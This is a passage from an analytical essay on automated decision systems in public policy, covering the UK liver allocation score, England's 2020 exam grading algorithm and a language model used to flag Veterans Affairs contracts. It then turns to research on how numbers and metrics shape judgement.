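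Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the Financial Times reported in 2023, discovered the effect of age by using an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built. Staff had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the system, but she didn't need to follow the statistics to enter her details, change her age and see how her score changed.

A longer horizon wouldn't be neutral either. People could reasonably hold that a year of life matters equally at any age, so the score should count every year it can predict. They could also hold that a 65-year-old with months to live has a stronger claim than a 30-year-old who can wait, even if the younger patient would gain more in total. The five-year score fits this second view fairly well, and its supporters can count it as a success that death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after the scheme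 began. But NHSBT described the aim as the greatest benefit, and the five-year limit moved the system towards the greatest urgency without anyone having to defend that change.

An NHSBT spokesperson said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The spokesperson was disputing a liver specialist's statement to the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The figures show that young adults can get a liver through the score, but not that they have an equal chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

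### Patients with liver cancer

Another choice, about how to group patients, caused problems for people with liver cancer. The developers had separate data on patients with and without cancer, and fitted separate models to predict how long each group would survive without a transplant. This is an ordinary statistical decision, and each model can look sensible alone, but the problem appears when NHSBT ranks both groups together.

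*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in the scheme's first three years. They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill. To find out why, the researchers added a cancer to the records of simulated patients without one and recalculated their scores. The chance of an offer fell, and for a small cancer, the predicted survival without a transplant roughly doubled.

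No doctor thinks cancer makes a sick person live longer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, so the model for cancer patients started from a better baseline. Someone reading the two formulas separately could easily have missed the error, because it lay in the comparison between them.

NHSBT's committee noticed the low number of offers to cancer patients before the researchers published their explanation. NHSBT's 2020 paper *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates* records the concern. Correcting the score then involved more choices. When statisticians refitted the models to newer data, they got unexpected results and reconsidered which registration year to use as the baseline. *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* reports that NHSBT's advisory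 group agreed in spring 2021 to switch from the earliest year to the latest group of years, 2013 to 2016.

The updated score came into use on 4 October 2022. Seven months later, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, NHSBT also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer, even though the effect was statistically significant. So the formula that ranks patients today depends partly on committee decisions about which statistical results to keep.

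### The current rule and its replacement

The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks most adults by the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, also describes the score as part of the scheme.

The score ranks patients for only some donated livers. Super-urgent patients come first. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients. For the rest, after several other priority groups, software randomly chooses between two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, which is ranked by score, and a 10% chance of picking a list for people with *variant syndromes*, serious liver problems that the usual measures don't capture well. That list is ranked by waiting time. NHSBT bases these percentages on each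 list's share of new registrations. If it had used each list's share of deaths or of days spent waiting, a different number of livers would have gone to each.

The scheme's overall results are mixed. NHSBT found that before 2018, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. One-year survival after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

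PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response by a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins before middle age, describes the draft recommendations of a review committee that reported in 2025. The committee proposed that a new score should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that it should measure need more broadly than the risk of death, perhaps including quality of life. It also recommended an appeals process and a calculator so that patients and doctors can work out the scores themselves. These proposals would change the system's main aim from benefit, which the original group had chosen, to need, as well as changing its time limit.

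Manas (2025) announced in the December issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, the health service's transplant bulletin, that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe had helped show that adding cancer to a patient's record lowered the chance of an offer. However, patients may have to wait for the new score. PSC Support notes that changes NHSBT's advisers had already agreed were still not in place more than five years later, and it wants those finished before or alongside the redesign.

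## Making a political compromise exact

The committee that reviewed the UK's liver scheme could at least say that it put need ahead of benefit. Many laws and policies never state such a preference, often because the people who passed them couldn't have agreed on one.

### Agreeing without a shared aim

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls these arrangements *incompletely theorized agreements*. People agree on a rule or principle but leave open either the reasons for it or what it requires in practice.

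Legislators sometimes agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. One may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because rare species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. Similarly, a judge who believes in retribution and one who believes in rehabilitation can apply the same table of sentences. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the US federal sentencing guidelines, on why the sentencing commission relied on past practice instead of reasoning from first principles. Breyer said there were good arguments on opposing sides, and suggested that doubters rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves, then compare lists with their friends.

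At other times people agree on a principle and skip the details. US legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by telling it to do what is "feasible" or "reasonable", or to leave "a margin of safety". Someone then has to work out what these words mean, and Sunstein points out that this person was not a party to the agreement.

Sunstein thinks agreeing on particular results has virtues, especially in courts. Judges have many cases and little time. They also have to keep working together, which is easier if nobody needlessly attacks a colleague's deepest convictions.

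Software can handle agreement on a specific rule much more easily than agreement on a vague term. A programmer can code a speed limit or a sentencing table without knowing why anyone supports it, because the politicians have already specified everything the program needs. Before a programmer can code "feasible", someone must finish the legislators' work by defining it precisely. A system that maximises something also needs the aim itself, which the supporters of the endangered species law never agreed on.

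### What happens when someone has to choose

Governments and the public increasingly want organisations to explain what their systems do, and engineers tend to treat this as a technical task. In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, a short article in *Science*, the economist Diane Coyle and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller (2020) argue that some of the hardest difficulties aren't technical. Having to state an objective may expose trade-offs that were previously hidden in a policy.

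Coyle developed the argument that September in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. One of her examples is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Suppose one firm has 200 employees and a 50% chance of repaying its loan, while another has 40 employees and a 90% chance. A government should lend to the first if it wants to save jobs, and to the second if it wants its money back. Ministers can publish criteria for who qualifies and launch a loan scheme without choosing between these aims. But Coyle argues that they have to specify an objective before they can automate the decision.

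Coyle's point holds for software that predicts or optimises, but it is a little too strong for software that only checks exact criteria. If the rule is that a firm must have lost a third of its sales, for example, software can check this while the ministers go on disagreeing about the purpose.

Some scholars welcome this pressure. Kleinberg and colleagues count visible trade-offs among the main benefits of algorithms. Coyle accepts that openness about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she doubts that it will end the conflicts it reveals. She writes, "Compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions." When a bank looks for fraud, it wants much the same thing as its customers, so stating the objective upsets nobody. In policing or welfare, people want different things, and some of them don't trust the institution that is asking. Coyle thinks governments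 should make their institutions trustworthy before they insist on transparent algorithms.

She is surely right that a precise objective can't make people agree. Her defence of vagueness is less convincing, because a vague policy also has losers. While ministers ignore the contradiction, a loan officer still turns down one of the two firms. The compromise suits the people who negotiated it, who probably didn't include the rejected firm's owner.

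### Who finishes the sentence

When a legislature writes a vague word like "feasible" into a law, agencies and courts normally decide what it means, and they have to give reasons. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that software changes this because code has to be specific. If the law leaves a question open and the agency doesn't answer it, the engineers must. Lawmakers used to deferring such questions may find that a programmer has settled them before any official or judge has looked at a case.

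Programmers may not realise that they are doing this. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 78 researchers, officials and industry staff. The participants discussed research which found that many failures to comply with the law happen because developers don't know what it requires or are confused about it. Large companies can afford specialist teams, while smaller ones often ignore the requirements.

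The engineers may work for a company that sells the system to the government, a situation Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger examine in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final decision. When it buys software, it follows purchasing rules, which deal with matters like price and fair competition between suppliers. The company may choose what the system predicts and how cautious it is. These choices can affect as many people as a formal rule would, but the public has no chance to comment and the agency may keep no record of the reasons for them.

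Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that agencies should treat such choices as policy, and make them with expert advice, public involvement and stated reasons. No agency could hold a consultation on each of the thousands of choices in a system, but it wouldn't need to, because most of them aren't value-laden. Someone still has to identify the ones that are, and an agency that leaves this to the vendor has given away an important part of the decision.

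### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, did hold a consultation. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus, so Ofqual had to find another way to award grades. The cancelled exams included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which decide whether many of them get into their chosen university.

Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), the consultation document, listed five aims. The regulator wanted to

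- give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams,
- use a common approach for as many students as possible,
- use a method that was transparent and easy to explain,
- protect students from systematic disadvantage, whatever their background, and
- choose something that the exam boards could deliver on time.

It would pursue these aims while maintaining standards over time, and where they conflicted, it would look for "an optimal balance".

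Teachers sent the exam boards a grade for each student in each subject, and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, because earlier research suggested that about half of such estimates are accurate, a third too high and a sixth too low. Teachers are better at ranking students than at estimating their grades, so for most schools the method used only the ranking.

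Roughly, the system started with the grades that a school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in previous exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. For example, a school might enter 20 students for chemistry each year, of whom 10% usually get an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's students have similar earlier results, the top two get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. Even if the best student is brilliant and her teachers gave her an A*, the highest grade, she gets an A because nobody from her school has recently done better.

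Ofqual also decided not to give schools credit for a trend of improving results, because few schools improve steadily enough for a model to predict the trend. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results (from exams taken at 16) that rose faster than the national average in both 2015 and 2016.

### The exception for small classes

A school's history says little about a subject that only a few of its students take. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report, explains how the regulator dealt with this. For each subject at each school, it calculated

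N = 1 / (0.5/c + 0.5/h),

where c is the number of students this year and h is the number in the past years that the model used. This is a kind of average, called the harmonic mean, that stays low if either number is low. When N was below 5, students simply got their teachers' grades. When N was above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − N)/10.

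Suppose a school has 6 students this year and had 18 in the past years. Then N is 9, and the teachers' grades get a weight of 0.6. If the teachers would give an A to 50% of the students and the prediction from the school's history is 20%, the target becomes 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%.

Choosing 5 and 15 as the cut-offs was a value judgement, although it looks like a statistical detail. Ofqual tested three pairs on data from 2019, assuming that teachers would be generous to 30% of students. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 0.43 percentage points with cut-offs of 1 and 10, by 0.89 points with 5 and 15, and by 1.51 points with 10 and 20. Higher cut-offs spare more students from a dubious prediction, but they also let more students benefit from their teachers' optimism.

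Ofqual could have cancelled out the national increase by lowering grades at schools with large classes. It refused, because this would have penalised those students to offset generous grades for others. That was a reasonable decision, but it meant that a student's chance of receiving a generous grade depended heavily on the subject.

| A-level subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood (%) | Grades at A or above, compared with the national prediction (percentage points) |
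|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4 | +19.7 |
| German | 69.7 | +15.8 |
| Music | 68.9 | +17.5 |
| Mathematics | 9.1 | +0.4 |
| Psychology | 8.3 | +0.5 |
| Biology | 8.1 | +0.6 |

The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives, and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often have large classes. Ofqual notes that such changes vary between types of school every year. The figures fit Coyle's view that private schools benefited most. Her claim that affluent private schools escaped the downgrading is too strong, though, because the rule applied to small classes at any school, and many private schools also have large classes.

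### Four days in August

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The exam boards had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2% of them. Even so, the national share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points.

People soon disagreed about whether the method had been unfair to poorer students. Schools Week reported in *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) that the share of the poorest students with a C or above was 10.42 percentage points lower than under their teachers' grades, compared with 8.34 points for the best-off. Ofqual replied in *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, and that better-off students lost more at the two highest grades.

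Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias after checking whether the gaps between groups were wider than in 2018 and 2019. Schools Week instead compared the results with what teachers had recommended. A student at a school with a poor record could accept that the gap was no wider than before and still object to inheriting it.

The decision to award the teachers' grades came on 17 August, according to Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says that the public had lost confidence in the calculated grades, so students got their teachers' grade wherever it was higher. More than two-thirds of A-level candidates had at least one subject upgraded. For 10% of candidates, the calculated grades had been three or more grades lower in total.

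The reversal also settled the conflict between the aims, but in the opposite direction. Teachers had put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. The authorities had tried to keep results close to those of earlier years, but now accepted by far the largest rise on record.

### Was the aim a secret?

Coyle uses this case to show what goes wrong without well-defined goals. She writes that the policy was meant to prevent grade inflation, but that nobody had stated this aim publicly beforehand, "or statisticians might have warned of the unintended consequences".

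The record contradicts her. The April consultation quotes the education secretary's instruction to ensure, as far as possible, that the "distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". It also explains that relying on teachers' grades would probably make results too lenient. In July, three weeks before results day, *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020), an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, described "no grade inflation" as central to Ofqual's policy since 2012.

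Some of the 12,623 responses to Ofqual's (2020) consultation also warned that the method would be unfair to students who had excelled at schools with weak results. In the decisions it published that May, Ofqual agreed that the model couldn't account for individuals who might do better than the statistics predicted. It pointed such students to an extra round of exams in the autumn, though many needed their grades in August to take up a university place.

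A narrower version of Coyle's claim is true. Ofqual published a general account of the method in advance but withheld the precise details until results day. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explains that some schools could otherwise have worked out their results early. The consultation had said the model would need to accommodate small classes but had not given the cut-offs. The phrase "an optimal balance" also left open which aim should take priority.

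That phrase is an example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Of the respondents, 89% supported the five aims, but only 54% supported giving more weight to a school's past results than to its teachers' grades, and 33% opposed it. They largely agreed on fairness and accuracy as general aims, but far fewer agreed with the way Ofqual proposed to apply them.

Coyle's factual mistake therefore doesn't damage her main argument. The government and Ofqual published the aim, and the conflict still arose once students could see their own grades. If the aim had been secret, its supporters could have said that publishing it would have prevented the conflict.

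The exact rule used in 2020 still did some good, because it made people ask how far one student's prospects should depend on keeping everyone's results stable. That question was worth asking before the pandemic, since exam boards also set grade boundaries in a normal year so that national results stay close to a statistical prediction. Few students notice, because their own exam papers decide who gets which grade.

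The people who made the decision also had the authority to make it. An elected minister gave the instruction, and a regulator with a legal duty to maintain standards carried it out. This differs greatly from a vendor choosing a cut-off that no official has examined. But ministers and regulators can also leave important choices to a technical team, and the cut-offs for small classes received much less public discussion than the five aims.

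### Instructions that stay vague

All these arguments depend on automation forcing somebody to be exact. But a government can now automate a decision by giving a language model a vague instruction, like the employer who asks a chatbot to "find good workers".

ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported on a case like this in June 2025. The Trump administration wanted to cancel contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. A software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that asked a language model whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that Veterans Affairs could do without it. He had no background in health care or government.

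His instructions, which ProPublica published, told the model to spare contracts for direct patient care and for necessary consultants whose work the department's staff couldn't do. The model was to mark a contract as munchable if the work was "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care. The instructions didn't explain how to count layers or which consultants were necessary.

The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. It also made factual errors, such as valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One paid for the upkeep of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Whether that machine is one layer away from veterans' care or several depends on what the department is for, which the instructions don't specify.

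The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and the engineer said he would never advise anyone to simply do what his code recommended. So the reporting doesn't establish how many cancellations the model caused. But it does show that a government can automate judgements about what is essential without first deciding what "essential" means.

Parts of the program were exact, but the word "necessary" remained vague. To stay within the model's limits, the engineer gave it only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so a later page explaining how the work helped patients couldn't affect the answer. This technical limit therefore influenced which contracts looked essential.

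One could defend this use of language models as an easy way to keep the helpful flexibility of vague rules. Sunstein himself argues that rules can be too crude for the variety of human affairs, and that the law should leave some of its meaning for people to settle when they apply it. But when a judge decides what "necessary" means, later judges can follow her reasoning. A program that sends each contract to a model separately has no such process, so its answer about one contract doesn't bind it on the next. If the agency switches to a newer model, the meaning of "necessary" may also change without anyone editing the text.

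Vague instructions can therefore combine the disadvantages of both approaches. The agency avoids the argument that an exact objective might have started, but the decision still passes to an engineer and a model that nobody chose for their judgement on veterans' health. A company that lost its contract could read the engineer's whole prompt and still not know what separated the contracts that were cut from those that were kept, whereas students in England could say within days which rule they objected to.

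An agency that wants to use a language model can recover some of what it loses. Before running the program, officials with the authority to cancel contracts could decide a few dozen difficult cases by hand and write down their reasons. They would probably disagree about some, and could then settle what "necessary" means before the model handles the rest.

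## How numbers change the judgement of those who use them

Once officials have agreed what "necessary" means and turned it into a score, they may stop asking whether they chose the right definition. Some historians, philosophers and psychologists think using numbers makes this more likely. If so, publishing an objective could make people less inclined to dispute it. That would be a problem for those who support written objectives because people can dispute them.

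In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a city that wants to build an overpass. Planners can easily produce figures on how much faster people will get to work, but it is harder to quantify whether the road will make the city uglier or weaken the community by putting a wall between two neighbourhoods. Nguyen worries that policymakers gradually lose sight of whatever they can't measure.

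### Numbers as a defence

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that unelected officials whom outsiders suspect of favouritism need to show that they didn't just do as they pleased. A calculation lets them claim that anyone following the same rules would have reached the same answer. Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, sums up their defence as "It's not me, it's just the numbers."

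One of Porter's examples is the US National Park Service, which uses cost-benefit analysis to justify spending on roads and buildings. It can estimate the extra profits of local businesses fairly objectively, but it also needs a figure for what visitors gain from being in the park. A 1948 analysis used 12.5 cents per visitor per day. At 25 cents, the estimated benefit to visitors would have doubled, and a project that failed the cost-benefit test might have passed.

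People who trust each other have less need to defend their judgements with numbers. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes his account of high-energy physicists. They depend on careful technical measurements, but leading researchers also rely heavily on what they know about one another when they judge a result. An agency may therefore use a formula because outsiders have little trust in the agency, whether or not a formula suits the decision.

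The defence can fail, as it did with England's exam grades in 2020. Students could compare the calculated grades with their teachers' grades, whereas a visitor to a national park in 1948 probably did not know that the 12.5 cents existed.

To add up a park's benefits, someone has to express an afternoon in the woods and a hotel's profits in the same unit. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this *commensuration*, comparing different things using a common metric. The US lung score, for example, turns expected survival, distance and childhood into points. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power as well as a technique. Once an agency has put a price on the woods, a visitor who thinks no sum could replace them must either argue for a higher price or reject the whole calculation.

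But refusing to name a price has a drawback too. If the Park Service had left recreation out of its analysis, it might have counted only the hotels' profits.

### Choosing between a number and a description

Historical cases can't easily show whether numbers themselves sway people, because officials usually have several reasons for a decision. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this question, with more than 23,000 people. Participants typically chose between two options with different strengths. One attribute, chosen at random for each person, appeared as a number, and the other appeared as words, letter grades, symbols or a bar.

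In one experiment, people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of dollar signs, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel. When the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars, 33.0% did. The table shows the results of all eight main experiments.

| Strength of option A | Strength of option B | People | Chose A when A's strength was a number | Chose A when B's strength was a number |
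|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel's rating | Hotel's price | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern's management grade | Intern's calculus grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site's transport links | Conference site's sustainability | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee's chance of advancing | Employee's chance of staying | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker's maths score | Worker's score at judging angles | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% |
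| Charity's finances | Charity's culture | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity's finances (US national sample) | Charity's culture | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park's benefit to the community | Park's efficiency | 998 | 84.1% | 75.0% |

The differences range from 9 to 30 percentage points, always in favour of the option that did better on the numerical attribute. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. Cohen's h, a common measure of the gap between two proportions, was 0.38 for the hotels, 0.25 for the workers and 0.62 for the charities in the national sample. Researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

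The experiment on promoting an employee also included groups who saw both attributes in the same form. One employee had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying with the company, and the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. When both chances were given as numbers, 27.9% of participants chose the first employee, compared with 32.7% when both were given in words, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. Participants had a key showing that "almost certain" meant 95% and "likely" meant 70%, so they could have converted the words to numbers.

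These results suggest that the problem comes from mixing numbers with descriptions. A caseworker faces this mix when seeing a risk score next to written notes about a family, as does a council when comparing an overpass's traffic figures with residents' letters.

Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they gave some people awkward fractions, such as 51/68 instead of the equivalent 75/100. People who saw round numbers were 9.1 percentage points more likely to choose the more beneficial park when its benefit was given as a number, while those who saw awkward fractions were 5.7 points less likely to. The effect was also stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

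Showing an attribute as a number seems to have changed people's choices without changing their priorities. This counts against another possible explanation, that people take a number as a sign that the attribute matters. When the researchers asked a separate group whether cost or the journey was more important in choosing a restaurant, 72.4% of those who saw the cost as a number said cost, as did 76.4% of those who saw the journey time as a number. If officials behave the same way, asking them what they value won't reveal that a score has swayed them.

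Giving extra weight to a number isn't always a mistake. In the experiment with workers, participants earned a bonus that depended on how well the person they hired had done in a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted quiz results better than angle scores did, and participants earned an average of 28 cents when the maths score was given as a number, compared with 26 cents when the angle score was. Similarly, a caseworker who gives extra weight to a risk score may make better decisions if the score is more informative than her notes. But she will make worse ones if it leaves out something important, as the hospital software did when it used medical costs as a measure of need.

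Unlike caseworkers, most of these participants were online volunteers who were paid about 32 cents for a two-minute survey and had no training in making the decision. Some experiments involved real donations, and one recruited people through adverts on Facebook and Instagram to vote on a $1,000 gift. That experiment attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people the researchers wanted, and the difference of about 13 points fell just short of statistical significance.

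Experienced staff can overrule a score, and Allegheny County's call screeners did so often enough to narrow the racial gap in investigations. Chang and colleagues also suspect that people may rely less on numbers where they find them distasteful, as in moral decisions. Deciding whether to investigate a family could easily be such a decision.

Someone who reads an agency's published objective may also never learn what it omits. The experiments didn't test this problem, because participants could see both attributes and only had to weigh them.

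Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* draws practical advice from the research. A doctor describing a cancer treatment can put a number on life expectancy more easily than on quality of life, so she should stress how large the effect on quality of life would be. The advice is sensible, but Chang and colleagues leave it to future research to confirm that making descriptions easier to compare reduces the bias.

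### Mistaking the measure for the aim

Accounting researchers have studied how managers confuse a measure with the goal it stands for, which is closer to what critics of stated objectives fear. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might measure its progress with a survey, and its managers might then act as though the survey score were customer satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*. In two experiments, people playing managers were more likely to do this when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

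That result suggests using several measures, but an automated decision system can easily undo this remedy by combining them into one score. Allegheny County's housing assessment, for example, combines its four predictions this way, so staff who see only the score again have a single measure.

Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, randomly assigned 80 online workers to four groups. The workers made decisions for an imaginary company whose culture emphasised either control or flexibility. Half received fixed pay, and half were paid according to performance. Performance pay increased surrogation, while culture made no significant difference. But with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

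It can be hard to tell surrogation from ordinary self-interest. Akinyele counts it as surrogation when lecturers raise students' grades towards the end of term because their university judges teaching by student evaluations. But the lecturers may know that generous grades aren't good teaching. If so, reminding them of the university's real aim won't help, and the university will have to change what it rewards.

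Pay can't fully explain surrogation, which means treating a measure as the aim. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper, reports that having a measure was enough to make managers do this, even when their pay didn't depend on it. It also offers evidence that surrogation takes less mental effort. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, which recorded people's brain activity as they read phrases about measures and phrases about strategies, is consistent with this. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for the measures. This may help explain why a survey score is easier to keep in mind than "satisfaction", but brain activity alone can't show that someone will make a worse decision.

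Some changes to how a company works seem to reduce surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped choose the strategy were less likely to surrogate. The researchers were surprised that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it didn't have the same effect. If the same is true in government, an agency can't expect a staff meeting about an objective to help much when someone else has already set that objective.

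Another option is to make the measurement system more flexible. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car company that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. Its managers may keep adding gadgets and neglect other kinds of innovation. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found, in an experiment on product innovation, that flexible performance measurement reduced surrogation. However, a public agency publishes an objective so that outsiders can hold its staff to it, and they will struggle to do so if staff can change what counts.

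None of these experiments followed an agency that had spent years working towards a published objective. Its staff might be less prone to surrogation than participants in a short experiment, because critics, courts and journalists can remind them of the original aim. Or they might be more prone to it, because budgets may depend on the measure and new employees may never have heard the debate that produced it. Something similar did happen at CarCorp, where predicting credit scores gradually replaced the goal of better sales leads.

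### Value capture

Nguyen calls it *value capture* when people adopt a simplified public measure as their own goal. For example, someone might start running to feel better and end up caring mostly about the distance on her watch. This differs from surrogation, where a manager loses sight of the company's aim, because the runner's own aim has changed.

Nguyen compares this with Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of bad faith, in which people avoid responsibility by pretending they have no choice. A police officer might tell himself that his role leaves him only one way to act. Someone who follows a metric can make the same excuse, even though whoever designed the metric made value judgements. Nguyen calls the process that hides those judgements *objectivity laundering*, because it resembles passing dirty money through a series of clean transactions.

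One method is to bury a judgement under a lot of calculation. To compare present costs with future benefits, an analyst needs a discount rate, which determines how much less a future dollar counts than one today. With an annual rate r, a benefit of B dollars in t years counts as

B / (1 + r)^t.

Nguyen's example is a chocolate factory that costs $1,000 now and returns $1,100 next year. The investment makes sense at a discount rate of 5%, which makes the return worth about $1,048 today, but not at 20%, which makes it worth about $917. Small differences in the rate matter much more over longer periods. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2% and $87,000 at 5%. Economists disagree on the correct rate, and Nguyen argues that there isn't one, because the choice depends on how much people value the future.

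The other method is to replace a complicated quality with something easy to measure. One of Nguyen's students suggested that weight loss was an objective measure of health. The scales may be accurate, but somebody still has to decide that weight is a good substitute for health.

Wine critics make a less obvious substitution. They usually score wines without food, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be dull with steak. This makes the scores more consistent, but it ignores how well a wine goes with food, which many drinkers care about. According to Nguyen, winemakers have responded by producing more wines with big, fruity flavours, which do well in tastings but often don't go with food in interesting ways. People who grow up with these wines may never learn how interesting wine can be with food.

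That would be a serious problem for a public agency, because people find it harder to criticise a measure that has changed what they expect. But the wine example doesn't show how often this happens. Some drinkers may prefer fruity wine anyway, and a score can help a customer who has no knowledgeable friend to ask.

Nguyen accepts that metrics are often useful. He thinks large-scale data works best for things that stay the same in different contexts, that people can count mechanically, and that don't involve a value judgement. Antibiotics suit this kind of data because they work in much the same way in most bodies and researchers can check whether the bacteria have gone. Health as a whole involves value judgements. A sprinter may accept knee pain in old age for a chance at a medal, while someone else would rather be able to walk comfortably at 80, so no single measure of a healthy knee suits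 them both.

These conditions would exclude nearly every system that allocates scarce help, because deciding who should get a flat or a lung always involves a value judgement. Yet the agency still has to choose, with or without a metric. Nguyen accepts that rough measures can be helpful for large populations, provided that nobody treats them as complete or as decisive for individuals. But when an automated decision system applies a threshold to one person's score, the measure often does decide that person's case.

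### Reasons that outsiders can check

Publishing an objective can affect the experts who must follow it as well as the people who read it. In a 2002 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people may shade the truth if they know that everything they write will become public. A head teacher, for instance, might write a bland reference instead of an honest one.

The experts O'Neill describes act as before and invent an acceptable reason afterwards. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage can go further. Experts often have reasons that only people with their training can appreciate, so if they have to justify themselves to the public, they may start doing only what they can easily explain, even when another decision would be better.

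Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it judged them largely by how little they spent on overheads such as administration and offices. Donors could easily understand why overheads might matter, but a charity that cuts them too far can't do its work properly. Nguyen says competition for good ratings pushed charities to operate with too few staff.

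Charity Navigator's ratings have since become broader. The scores in Chang and colleagues' charity experiments covered culture and community as well as finances. So a published measure can change, but this doesn't help the charities that cut staff before it did.

Nguyen makes a related argument about *intimate reasons*, which people can understand only if they share certain experiences. A publicly funded support programme for LGBTQ+ people, for example, may make decisions for good reasons that a hostile public wouldn't recognise. If the programme has to justify every decision to that public, its staff may stop acting on what they know.

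The same pressure could affect staff who work with an automated decision system. For example, a housing caseworker might have learned that some tenants sound calmest when they are in the most trouble. She might think one of them needs help despite his low score, but leave the score alone because overruling it requires written evidence and "he was too calm" would look foolish on the form. Requiring staff to record their reasons can show an agency what its formula leaves out, but it may also stop them from acting on reasons they can't put into words.

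A caseworker's hunch may be a prejudice, and Nguyen concedes that experts who work out of sight are also free to be "selfish, nepotistic, biased, and careless". He thinks the conflict between trust and transparency is a real dilemma that people can only settle case by case. Close monitoring is easiest to justify when the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned. It does the most harm when skilled, decent experts answer to people who don't understand the work.

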